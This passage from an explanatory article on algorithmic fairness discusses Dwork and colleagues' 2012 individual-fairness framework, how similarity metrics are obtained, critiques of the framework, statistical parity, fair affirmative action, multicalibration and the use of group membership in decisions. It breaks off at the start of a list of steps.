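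Membership enters the framework through comparisons between people from different groups. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that the title meant "cross-cultural awareness", and illustrated it with a version of the same example. The 2012 paper suggests that machine learning could help to measure distances within a group, but that comparing people across groups may require human insight and knowledge of the field. But the metric can ignore membership if a qualification means the same thing in every group. The paper's separate method for forcing equal outcomes does need group labels, because it relaxes the condition between groups.

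### How "awareness" came to mean knowing membership

The stronger claim, that fairness depends on membership data, developed gradually after 2012, partly through Dwork's own later work. In *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, Dwork and Mulligan (2013) warned that privacy rules can make discrimination harder to find by limiting data on race or gender. They imagined a system that offers discounts to customers who shop for free weights and men's shirts, and so routinely offers them to men but not to women. To avoid this, its designers need to know that men and women shop differently. Dwork and Mulligan argued that data on protected traits help people avoid this kind of discrimination when they build systems and detect it in existing ones. They still suggested that outsiders, such as policymakers, should define who counts as similar.

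In a New York Times interview excerpted in The Living Library's *Algorithms and Bias*, Dwork summarized the 2012 paper as observing that fairness sometimes requires using sensitive information during classification. The summary is accurate only with the word "sometimes". *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), which Dwork co-wrote, studied how to use race or gender to make classifiers fairer and more accurate where this is legal and ethical. This proposal was new and did not follow from the Lipschitz condition.

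Other researchers made the need for group membership sound more general. *Blind Justice* (2018) states that anyone who wants to check and enforce rules against disparate impact "must have access to the sensitive attributes" of the people in the training data, although it proposes encrypting those attributes. In *Awareness in Practice* (2019), Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed describe awareness of sensitive attributes as access to labeled data on race, ethnicity, sex and similar characteristics, whereas "awareness" had earlier referred to a metric. Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, likewise recommend actively using such attributes to observe and control discrimination.

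By 2020 this reading was common enough that *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) called awareness of protected groups the consensus position in machine learning. The paper credits Dwork and colleagues with a powerful argument that designers should not cancel out protected traits, because those traits may provide valuable context. Its own example is a technology company that counts how many elective computer science courses each applicant has taken. Minority students take fewer, partly because they feel alienated, and in the made-up data the number of courses predicts performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority. Like the case of the engineers and the economists, this example shows that group membership can be essential to interpreting a qualification, but not that every fair system needs it.

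Much of the disagreement disappears once a writer's definition of fairness is clear. The stronger claim is true almost by definition for disparate impact, statistical parity and equal error rates, because they all compare groups. It is false for the 2012 definition, which compares individuals and requires only a metric.

Some theorists have kept the original meaning. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) still uses "awareness" to refer to the metric, but its method needs only a small random sample of the distances rather than the full metric. Its guarantee is weaker because it protects similar subpopulations instead of every similar pair of people.

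## Who decides which people are similar

Almost no task has the metric that the 2012 definition needs, a difficulty Dwork and colleagues acknowledged. In 2020, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues still knew of no widely accepted metric for most machine-learning tasks. They reported in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness as impractical for this reason.

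### What the 2012 paper proposed

Ideally, a metric would express the truth about who is similar to whom, but Dwork and colleagues expected that in practice it would be society's best current approximation. They wanted it to be public and open to continual revision, whether it came from a regulator or a civil rights organization. They pointed out that institutions already use metrics without publishing them. For example, credit scores are used to rank borrowers, and some colleges rank applicants by a mixture of grades and test scores. Publishing such a metric would let people object to it, though it would not make the metric right.

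They suggested building a new metric by starting with the distances within one group. Experts would then match each member of the other group with the most similar person in the first group for the task at hand. In the example of the engineers and the economists, an expert might match a talented minority engineer with a talented majority economist, and the engineer would be given the economist's distances to everyone else. This method requires knowing who belongs to which group, and it makes one group the standard for measuring the other.

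Experts' time is expensive, and Dwork and colleagues did not determine how many distances a panel would have to supply. Much of the later research tries to answer that question.

### Asking people for comparisons

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognize similarity without having to define it. Few people could say that two applicants are exactly 0.37 apart, so Ilvento mostly asks the arbiter the easier question of whether applicant A is more like B or C.

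The procedure starts by choosing one person as a reference. The arbiter's comparisons sort everyone else by their distance from that person, and the arbiter then gives numerical distances at a few points along the sorted list. If r is the reference person and D is the arbiter's metric, the estimated distance between x and y is

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

For 1,000 applicants, the sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. If errors of 0.1 are acceptable, the arbiter gives fewer than 150 numerical distances instead of one for each of the 499,500 pairs.

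The method guarantees that no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than the chosen error. Underestimates are safe for applicants, because they only make the fairness condition stricter, but they can harm the decision-maker. If two applicants are both 0.5 from the reference person, their estimated distance is 0 even if they are completely different, so a bank would have to give them the same chance of a loan. Using several reference people and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces this problem.

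Ilvento's main results assume that all arbiters agree, though a relaxed version lets arbiters answer that a comparison is too close to call. Ilvento expects real arbiters to disagree and considers this useful because it may reveal that society has no shared view of similarity for the task. If the arbiters agree but no algorithm can reproduce their judgments, the task may always need human oversight. Ilvento does not say who the arbiters should be, or whether disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

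In the newer *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), Olson, Deng and colleagues ask the same kind of question but allow for inconsistent answers. They assume that answers are partly random, and more reliable when the difference is large. They prove that their algorithm quickly approaches the true metric, but they have to assume that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, a weighted combination of the differences between two people's recorded features. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) warns that human judgments may not fit any such formula. They may even violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. Ilvento's guarantee also depends on that rule.

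### Protecting subgroups with fewer judgments

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, which protects similar subpopulations instead of every similar pair, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum ask a panel for the distances of only a random sample of pairs. The designers also choose a large collection of comparison sets, each consisting of many pairs. A classifier satisfies their condition, metric multifairness, if for every set S in the collection

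average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

where f(x) is the score that the classifier gives to person x, and τ is a small tolerance.

Comparing only whole groups would offer weak protection. If one group has better credit than another on average, the average distance between them is large, so a lender could favor unqualified members of the first group over qualified members of the second and still meet the condition. A set that pairs the qualified members of both groups prevents this because its average distance is small. If that average and τ are both 0.05, at least half the pairs must have scores within 0.2 of each other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

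The number of judgments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets, so going from a thousand sets to a million only about doubles it. It also grows as the smallest set becomes rarer in the sample, so protecting small minorities takes more judgments. The experts can take group membership into account even if the lender never sees it. Kim and colleagues described their results as theoretical and left practical tests to others.

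### Learning a metric from data

Mukherjee and colleagues offer two methods that can work with existing data. FACE starts from groups of examples that should be treated as equivalent, finds the main ways in which they differ, and makes the metric ignore those differences. EXPLORE starts from pairs labeled as comparable or not, and adjusts the distances so that comparable pairs are close together. FACE makes better use of clean data, while EXPLORE is less affected by noisy labels. Both methods have statistical guarantees. If the supposedly equivalent examples also differ in relevant ways, more data reduces FACE's error only up to a point.

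They first tested the methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as equivalent, reasoning that a résumé screener should treat all names alike. With ordinary distances, European-American and African-American names differed in how closely they were associated with pleasant words, and male and female terms differed in their association with careers. Each method removed five of seven such associations and preserved harmless ones, such as the link between flowers and pleasant words.

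The second test used EXPLORE to help predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000. One version discarded gender when making predictions. When the researchers changed a person's gender and race, 99.3% of this version's predictions stayed the same, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary model. Its accuracy, averaged over the two income groups, was 78.9%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary model.

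Even this version needed gender labels to build the metric, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted two people as comparable if they had different genders and were in the same income group. If an employer underpays a woman who is as skilled as a highly paid man, their recorded incomes put them in different groups and they don't count as comparable, so the metric can preserve the injustice.

### Tests with people

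Participants in the hiring study *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) overwhelmingly defined fairness as treating similar people similarly, but the study left open what should make two job seekers similar. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites earlier findings that experts rely on group measures, while other stakeholders emphasize fairness to individuals or a mixture of the two.

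Several projects have asked people about the defendants in the COMPAS data. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) fitted metrics to human judgments of reoffending predictions. It suggests that ratings of single cases, which people have often already made, may be easier to obtain than the comparisons Ilvento prefers. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment that would let crowdworkers settle whether the metric should include race, a moral question that courts and philosophers still dispute. The crowdworkers would judge pairs of similar defendants with very different risk scores, and researchers would drop race if a metric that included it conflicted with those judgments more than one without it.

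*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) collected separate standards from different communities. Ten annotators judged the similarity of 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Thirty Black and 30 white respondents then judged whether the gap in risk scores was acceptable in each of 200 pairs from their own community, giving 12,000 answers. Because no pair included both a Black and a white defendant, these judgments do not establish how similar a Black defendant is to a white one, the comparison Dwork and colleagues thought most likely to need human insight.

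### Objections to relying on a metric

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness. Capable applicants can rightly complain about a college that rejects everyone, even though it meets this condition. Defenders can reply that the 2012 method also minimizes the decision-maker's loss, and a college that wants students would lose by rejecting everyone. This reply only partly works, because with the relative measure, the bank in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla minimized its loss by refusing all three.

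Fleisher also objects that human arbiters are biased. They often share the same biases, so asking more people does not cancel them out. Ilvento had suggested asking an arbiter whether a trait such as race should affect a particular judgment and, if the answer is no, showing other arbiters the same case with the trait removed or changed. This could expose some bias, but Ilvento acknowledges that it is not a complete solution, and hobbies or languages could still reveal the trait.

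A deeper problem is that the 2012 definition of fairness is circular. Fleisher imagines two universities whose admissions systems learn from past decisions. One system favors white applicants, and predicts success accurately because the campus and the job market are racist. The other admits more Black applicants because its university adds points to their SAT scores to make up for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. A metric that allows the second system and forbids the first has to include a prior judgment about how race may matter. Fleisher concludes that the definition cannot explain what fairness is, though it remains a useful way to combine existing judgments. This barely weakens the practical proposal, since Dwork and colleagues always expected society to supply the metric.

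Some values are also hard to measure on a single scale. Fleisher describes a committee that cannot choose between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then gains 20 points on the SAT, and the committee still cannot choose. If the committee assigned each applicant an exact distance from an ideal student, Bridget could not be equal to Claire both before and after the improvement. This matters less in practice because the fairness condition doesn't require the committee to rank the two women. The committee can place them close together and give them nearly equal chances of admission.

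### Whether measured differences are real

Even honest arbiters need to know how far to trust the records. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that matter for a decision from the measurements that stand in for them. A college may care about ability but see only SAT scores and grades. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about the relationship:

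- "What you see is what you get": the measurements almost preserve the true distances between people.
- "We're all equal": the true qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, or the college should act as if they did because any differences come from circumstances outside people's control.

Under the first assumption, they prove that treating people with similar measurements similarly also protects people who are truly similar. Under the second, they prove that methods that equalize outcomes between groups prevent discrimination. Either assumption can cause harm if it is wrong. If a test understates one group's ability, giving similar chances to people with similar scores carries that error into the decisions. If the groups do differ in the relevant quality, equalizing outcomes disadvantages the group that performs better.

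Data rarely show which assumption is correct, because the true qualities are usually hidden. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of police who arrest one group more often for the same crime. Recorded reoffending then differs between the groups even if actual reoffending doesn't. A better measurement occasionally exists, as when arterial blood samples revealed the error in the oximeter readings. Both assumptions can also be false, if a real difference exists and the measurements exaggerate it.

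Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this kind of disagreement explains most supposed conflicts between individual and group fairness. Suppose a college decides that discrimination costs one group's members an average of 100 SAT points. It can respond to this injustice by equalizing admission rates, or by defining an applicant from that group with 1500 points as similar to one from the other group with 1600. Binns adds that individual fairness doesn't treat people as unique either, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same treatment.

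Binns makes a good case that the principles are compatible, but the college still has to decide what caused the gap. A correction based on the average is also crude, since it gives the same 100 points to applicants who faced very different obstacles. In a more precise example from Binns, an applicant who took an exam in their second language may be more capable than a native speaker with the same score. A college could adjust for language without recording anyone's ethnicity.

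### Fair decisions that are unfair in combination

A good metric for one decision doesn't guarantee fairness when several decisions interact. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use the example of an employer and a seller of household goods who compete for one advertising space. In an invented version of this case, Dana and Eli are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for both equally often. Dana is a new parent and more likely to buy household goods, so the seller may fairly bid for her more often. The seller offers more, so it wins whenever both bid.

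| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the seller bids | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 8% | 56% |

Each advertiser is fair by the metric for its own task, but Dana is one-seventh as likely as Eli to see the job advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove more generally that, for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics and any rule for choosing between competing bids, some pair of fair classifiers becomes unfair when combined.

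The website could fix the problem by choosing one advertiser at random, with equal odds, and letting only that advertiser decide whether to bid. Dana and Eli would then each have a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But the space would stay empty more often, 15% of the time instead of 2% for Dana and 45% instead of 14% for Eli.

Decisions can also combine in sequence, as when a student needs both a college place and enough financial aid to accept it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore recommends analyzing a whole system for bias, including the people and procedures around the software. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that researchers know little about how fairness guarantees combine across several AI systems, though they understand well how privacy losses add up.

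Group statistics can also hide the problem. Suppose the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that this can equalize the rates at which men and women see the advertisement by reaching more women without young children, while new mothers still see the seller's advertisement instead. The employer may be unable to detect this from its own records because the law may forbid it to ask who is a parent.

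## Equal outcomes between groups and the 2012 method for reaching them

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues argued that statistical parity is not enough to define fairness, because a decision-maker can give two groups the same rate of good outcomes and still choose the wrong people within one of them. The last example, with the new mothers, is one case of this problem.

### Unfair decisions that satisfy parity

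In the first loan example, the bank lends to half of group A. It could reach parity by refusing the 20 applicants in group B who have a 90% chance of repaying and lending to 50 of the 80 who have a 10% chance. Only about 5 of those 50 would repay. The bank would lose money, but its records would then seem to justify refusing group B in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Choosing borrowers carelessly can do similar damage, since only about 13 of 50 picked at random from group B would repay. Something similar apparently happens in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the best ones.

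Parity for a whole group also leaves its subsets unprotected. Suppose one in ten HIV-positive people has AIDS. A company could turn away everyone with AIDS, along with a random tenth of HIV-negative people, and still accept 90% of both groups. Advertisers can exploit the same weakness by showing an ad to members of a group who are likely to want the product and to an equal proportion of non-members who are unlikely to want it. Nearly everyone who clicks will then belong to the group, so the advertiser can infer membership from a click.

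Reverse tokenism means rejecting one excellent majority applicant as cover for discriminating against the protected group. It is just as hard to detect from group rates, because if the majority has 900 applicants, one rejection changes its acceptance rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Parity may still be useful, even though these examples show that it is not enough. In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) reexamines the arguments against parity in the 2012 paper and another influential paper and finds them "rather weak". Dwork and colleagues themselves acknowledge one advantage. When every outcome goes to the same share of each group, a person's outcome reveals nothing about their group membership, so a company that sees only the outcome cannot use it as a proxy for membership. Some organizations apply parity, particularly in human resources, according to *On the Moral Justification of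 Statistical Parity* (2020).

### How large a gap the Lipschitz condition allows

A classifier that treats similar people similarly may or may not produce parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest possible gap between two groups' outcomes depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric. They measure this with the Earthmover distance, which treats the groups as two piles of earth of equal weight, each spread evenly over the group's members. The work of moving weight from one person to another is the amount moved times the distance between them, and the Earthmover distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other.

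In symbols, let S be the minority, T the majority, and h(x, y) the weight moved from minority member x to majority member y. Then

d_EM(S, T) = min over h of Σ h(x, y) d(x, y)

where no h(x, y) is negative, the weight leaving each x is 1/|S|, and the weight reaching each y is 1/|T|.

With total variation as the measure of difference, and no two people more than 1 apart, the theorem is

largest gap between the groups' rates = d_EM(S, T)

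The gap cannot be larger because any plan for moving the weight pairs minority members with majority members, and the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in chances within each pair to the distance between the two people. The groups' average chances can therefore differ by no more than the average distance between paired members. To show that some fair classifier reaches this limit, Dwork and colleagues use duality, a standard method for turning a minimization problem into an equivalent maximization problem. With the relative measure, the Earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but they left the exact maximum as an open question.

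The paper illustrates the problem with a population in which the metric reflects credit scores and divides people into two clusters. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Weaker credit | Stronger credit |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Majority (900 people) | 90 | 810 |

Suppose that people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and the clusters are 1 apart. Matching the minority's distribution to the majority's means moving 80% of its weight from the weaker cluster to the stronger one, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender can produce the full gap of 80 percentage points by offering good terms to everyone in the stronger cluster and nobody in the weaker one, so 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority get them. If the clusters are only 0.3 apart, the Earthmover distance is 0.24. A lender that gives the weaker cluster no chance of good terms can then give the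 stronger cluster at most a 30% chance, which produces a gap of 24 points.

The theorem lets a regulator calculate the worst case before anyone builds a classifier, if the regulator has the metric and knows who belongs to each group. It also shows that the Lipschitz condition gives little protection to a group that the metric places far from everyone else. With the clusters 1 apart, a lender hostile to the minority could replace the weaker cluster's offer with an insulting advertisement, driving away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority without breaking the condition.

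Requiring parity as well would prevent this, but the lender would then have to ignore credit altogether. The condition gives everyone within a cluster the same chance of good terms, p in the weaker cluster and q in the stronger. The minority's rate is then 0.9p + 0.1q and the majority's is 0.1p + 0.9q, and these are equal only if p = q.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a related conflict for predictions made without randomness. Under mild assumptions, the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity break a Lipschitz condition unless the original predictions already satisfied parity. Their condition treats people with the same qualifications as identical whatever their group, whereas a metric of the 2012 kind can take group membership into account. They also consider a looser rule that lets predictions for nearly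 identical people differ by up to a fixed amount. Under this rule, a decision-maker can always narrow the gap between groups somewhat, provided that this amount is larger than the distance at which people count as nearly identical.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to require parity and relax the Lipschitz condition between the groups, while keeping it within each group. They call this two-step method fair affirmative action.

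The first step gives each minority member x a list μ_x of the probabilities of being matched with each majority member. The procedure chooses these lists to minimize the average distance between minority members and their matches, under two constraints. Similar minority members must have similar lists, and the matches as a whole must be spread evenly over the majority, within a small error ε.

The second step runs the linear program from the original method on the majority alone. The decision-maker's loss for giving outcome a to majority member y now includes its losses on the minority members matched with y:

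L′(y, a) = L(y, a) + Σ μ_x(y) L(x, a)

Each minority member then receives the average treatment of their matches, as if the lender had picked one match at random and treated the minority member the same way.

In the credit example, the 10 minority members with stronger credit are always matched with majority members who also have stronger credit. The other 90 are matched within the weaker cluster one time in nine, and with the stronger cluster the rest of the time. If the lender gives good terms to the majority's stronger cluster and not to its weaker one, the chances of good terms are:

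| | Lipschitz condition for everyone | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, weaker credit (90) | 0% | 89% |
| Minority, stronger credit (10) | 100% | 100% |
| Majority, weaker credit (90) | 0% | 0% |
| Majority, stronger credit (810) | 100% | 100% |
| Whole minority | 10% | 90% |
| Whole majority | 90% | 90% |

Parity holds up to the error ε, and within each group similar people still have similar chances. But similar people in different groups can have very different chances. A minority member and a majority member with equally weak credit are at distance 0, yet their chances differ by 89 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on such violations. Each minority member's violation is the largest amount by which any comparison with a majority member exceeds the permitted difference. The average violation is at most the average distance between minority members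 and their matches, which is 0.8 in this example.

Keeping the matches close protects the minority's strongest members. A lender that had to satisfy only parity and the Lipschitz condition within each group could give good terms to all 90 minority members with weaker credit and to none of the 10 with stronger credit. The minority's rate would be 90%, the same as the majority's, but the lender would be building the bad record that Dwork and colleagues warned about. Under their method, the 10 receive the same treatment as the majority members with stronger credit.

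The method doesn't guarantee that the minority gains, however. In this example, the lender's losses favor good terms for the stronger cluster only if the loss from a good offer to someone with weaker credit is less than about ten times the loss from a poor offer to someone with stronger credit. Above that level, the lender loses least by giving good terms to nobody, and both groups' rates fall to zero. Dwork and colleagues mention a version that leaves the minority out of the loss calculation, for example because the lender has done no market research on it. In that version, the lender would keep making good offers to the majority's stronger cluster, and the minority would share in them regardless of the losses from offers to its members.

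The method requires group membership, first to divide people into two groups before matching them, and then to decide each application, because an applicant with weak credit has an 89% chance of good terms in one group and no chance in the other. A lender that saw only the credit clusters could reach parity only by giving everyone the same chance. Xu and Strohmer describe the basic idea of the 2012 paper as using sensitive information to reduce unfairness, which fits this method much better than it fits the Lipschitz condition.

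Such preferential treatment is illegal in some contexts, and whether it is justified is a separate question. Dwork and colleagues give a technical reason for relaxing the condition between groups. Distances between people in different groups may be less reliable than distances within a group. If experts can't confidently compare a minority applicant with a majority applicant, breaking the condition between them is less serious.

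### Changing the metric instead

A second approach keeps the Lipschitz condition for everyone but changes the distances. Dwork and colleagues link it to the view that a metric can miss potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. On this view, one of the minority's strongest members is in fact similar to one of the majority's strongest, even if their records differ. The new metric should stay as close as possible to the old one while making the Earthmover distance between the groups small. By the theorem, every classifier that is fair under the new metric then comes close to parity.

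Adjusting the metric also requires knowing group membership, but it rests on a different moral claim, that the original distances were wrong. Fair affirmative action accepts those distances and treats each departure from them as a loss. If the distances were wrong, an applicant who loses a place to someone with a weaker record has not been passed over for a less similar or less deserving person. A college that merely wants a more diverse class can't honestly say its distances were wrong without evidence that its records understate the minority's abilities.

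Eleven years later, three researchers studied a similar correction for predictions. Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023), in *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, asked when an algorithm can learn people's chances of success in a fairer world, given only outcomes from the real one. One correction that works leaves group A's scores alone and changes each score p in group B to

α + (1 − α)p, where α = (average of A − average of B) / (1 − average of B)

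In the first loan example, the average chances of repayment are 50% and 26%, so α is about 0.32. A 10% score in group B becomes 39%, a 90% score becomes 93%, and the group's average rises to 50%.

A simpler correction, adding 20 points to every score in a group up to a maximum of 100%, cannot be learned from data. If everyone in the group has a 50% chance of success, the correction raises the average to 70%. If half are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, only the second half's scores rise, and the average becomes 60%. Outcomes look the same in both cases, so no data can show which corrected average is right. The three researchers prove that an algorithm can learn a correction if and only if the correction does not depend on this kind of distinction. The parity correction meets this condition because it uses only the groups' averages. It can therefore be learned, but this does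 not show that a fairer world would have equal averages.

### Overlapping groups

Dwork and colleagues left open how to give preferential treatment to several overlapping protected groups. Their method compares one group with everyone else. A Black woman could be matched with white applicants because of her race and with men because of her sex, and the two sets of matches might give her different chances.

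Checking each trait separately can also miss unfairness to people with particular combinations of traits. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, in which a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or white men. They call this fairness gerrymandering. It is a version of the subset problem from 2012, and it arises in practice without anyone intending it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common methods for making classifiers fair often met the requirements for single traits while substantially violating them for combinations.

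Treating every combination of traits as its own group turns ten yes-or-no traits into 1,024 groups, many of which may contain few people or none. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) can handle such combinations, although the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of traits. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) derives the most accurate classifier when the groups may overlap in any way. This solves part of the 2012 problem, since it controls the groups' rates but does not require similar treatment for similar people within each group.

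Kearns and colleagues set a limit for every subgroup that a chosen type of rule can define from protected traits:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − subgroup's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

In their example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so the left-hand side is 0.125. Weighting by group size makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If γ is 0.01, the rate for a subgroup with a tenth of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 10 points, while a subgroup with a hundredth of the population has no protection. The definition must also limit which subgroups it covers, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misjudged.

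Checking so many subgroups one at a time would take too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated subgroup is essentially as hard as predicting the classifier's decisions from protected traits alone. If a rule based on race, sex and age predicts who gets a loan better than a simple guess, the loan rate is unusual either for the people who fit the rule or for those who don't. No efficient algorithm can always find such a rule, but ordinary learning methods often do. The auditor needs only each person's protected traits, the decision and, to check error rates, the true outcome, so a lender can keep the rest of its data secret.

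A game between two algorithms can be used to build a fair classifier. The Learner proposes classifiers, the Auditor looks for the subgroup that each one treats worst, and the Learner adjusts. With ideal learning methods, the game leads to the most accurate random mixture of classifiers that meets the fairness limit. In a test on crime data with 18 protected attributes, a practical version approximately equalized rates of wrong acceptance across a very large class of subgroups while still making useful predictions.

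### Accurate scores for many subgroups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, independently proposed multicalibration, a guarantee for many subgroups that does not equalize outcomes. Ordinary calibration allows a lender to give everyone in a poor community the same score, equal to the community's average chance of repayment, which hurts the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within every sufficiently large subgroup that a simple rule can identify from the data. If the community's reliable borrowers form such a subgroup, their scores must reflect their higher chance of repayment.

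The algorithm looks for a subgroup whose members repay at a different rate than their scores imply, corrects those scores, and repeats until it finds no more. Each correction brings the scores closer to people's true chances of repaying, so the guarantee barely reduces accuracy. Parity often reduces accuracy, and in some cases it would be plainly harmful. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a genetic test that reported equal risks would mislead its customers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues want the test to predict accurately within both populations instead.

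Multicalibration guarantees accuracy only with respect to the recorded outcomes. If discrimination has lowered a community's wages, accurate scores will reflect the lower wages. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues agree that preferential treatment may be appropriate in such cases. Multicalibration is therefore an alternative to fair affirmative action only where the recorded outcomes are a fair basis for decisions.

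The subgroups don't have to involve protected traits, but leaving those traits out can hide serious errors. In the example of the engineers and the economists, a predictor that uses only degrees gives every economist the same score, which is far too high for economists in the minority. An algorithm needs group membership to find and correct this error.

Researchers have since found uses for multicalibration beyond fairness. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) explains that a suitably general version yields a single predictor that performs well for a broad class of loss functions, whereas in the 2012 framework the data owner has to solve a new linear program for each vendor's losses. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) applied multicalibration to car insurance and found that it improved the premiums' performance. *The Sample Complexity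 of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving a standard measure of error takes roughly eight times as much data. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when predictions arrive one after another, multicalibration can be strictly harder than ordinary calibration.

Companies were slow to adopt it, partly because earlier methods required them to list every group in advance. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of models. Engineers name only the features to protect, such as age and country, and decision trees search for combinations where the scores are wrong. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the largest calibration error across an extensive set of subgroups by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad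 and 36% for the original algorithm, even though only the original algorithm was given the list.

At Meta, it outperformed a standard calibration method in 24 of 27 live tests. Those results explain why a company would adopt the method, but the tests measured how well the models predicted overall, not how much any protected group benefited.

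## Using group membership in training and in the decision

Fair affirmative action requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Many other methods use group membership only in training and decide on new applicants without it. As a result, their decisions often cannot take into account what was learned about the groups in training.

### Scores that mean different things

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone with an ability of at least 600, but sees only test scores. Everyone in one group receives coaching that adds 50 points to their score, while the other group receives none and scores at their ability. With a single cutoff of 600, the college admits a coached applicant with an ability of 550 and rejects an uncoached applicant with an ability of 590.

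If the college's records link past students' scores and groups to their later performance, it can use membership in training to learn that coaching adds 50 points. But if it doesn't know new applicants' groups, it can only adjust every score by the same amount, which leaves the applicants in the same order. If it does know, it can set a cutoff of 650 for the coached group and 600 for the other, so that both correspond to an ability of 600. The coached applicant with an ability of 550 no longer gets in. If that leaves places empty, the college can lower both cutoffs by 10 points and admit the uncoached applicant with 590.

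If the two groups are equally able, the more accurate rule here also produces equal outcomes. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, work out when this happens for scores that follow bell curves. The groups must have the same base rate, and their scores must follow the same pattern except for a shift or stretch of the whole scale, such as the shift caused by a coaching bonus. The most accurate rule that uses group membership then gives both groups the same acceptance rate and the same error rates. When base rates differ, the decision-maker has to give up some accuracy or some of this equality.

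### The best rule and the learned rule

Letting a decision rule use group membership cannot make the best achievable result worse, because the rule can still give membership no weight. This holds for any goal that depends only on decisions and outcomes, such as accuracy, profit, or accuracy with equal acceptance rates, but not for someone who objects to the use of group membership itself.

It also does not cover rules learned from little data. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 majority borrowers, 84% of whom repaid, and of only 25 minority borrowers, whose true repayment rate is 80%. If the lender ignores membership, it estimates 84% for everyone, which is 4 points too high for the minority. An estimate from the 25 minority records would typically be off by about 8 points. With 100 minority records, the typical error falls to 4 points, so the lender needs more than 100 for the separate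 estimate to be better.

Economists have nonetheless argued for giving the algorithm all available predictors, including group membership. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions, for example by setting different cutoffs for each group, but not how it makes them. However many students the college wants from each group, it does best by admitting those with the highest predicted performance in that group, so it always wants the most accurate predictions. In their empirical example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. They warn that blinding an algorithm to race, though intuitive, may do harm.

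In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biased data. They argue that a planner who cares about equity and builds the algorithm herself should train it the same way as a planner who doesn't care about equity, because even biased data are useful if they contain some signal. Both arguments assume that the decision-maker can then treat the groups' predictions differently, which a college that must apply one cutoff to everyone can't do.

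### A cutoff for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to equalize error rates without retraining a model. For a lender, the method has four steps:

1. Take the existing score as it is.
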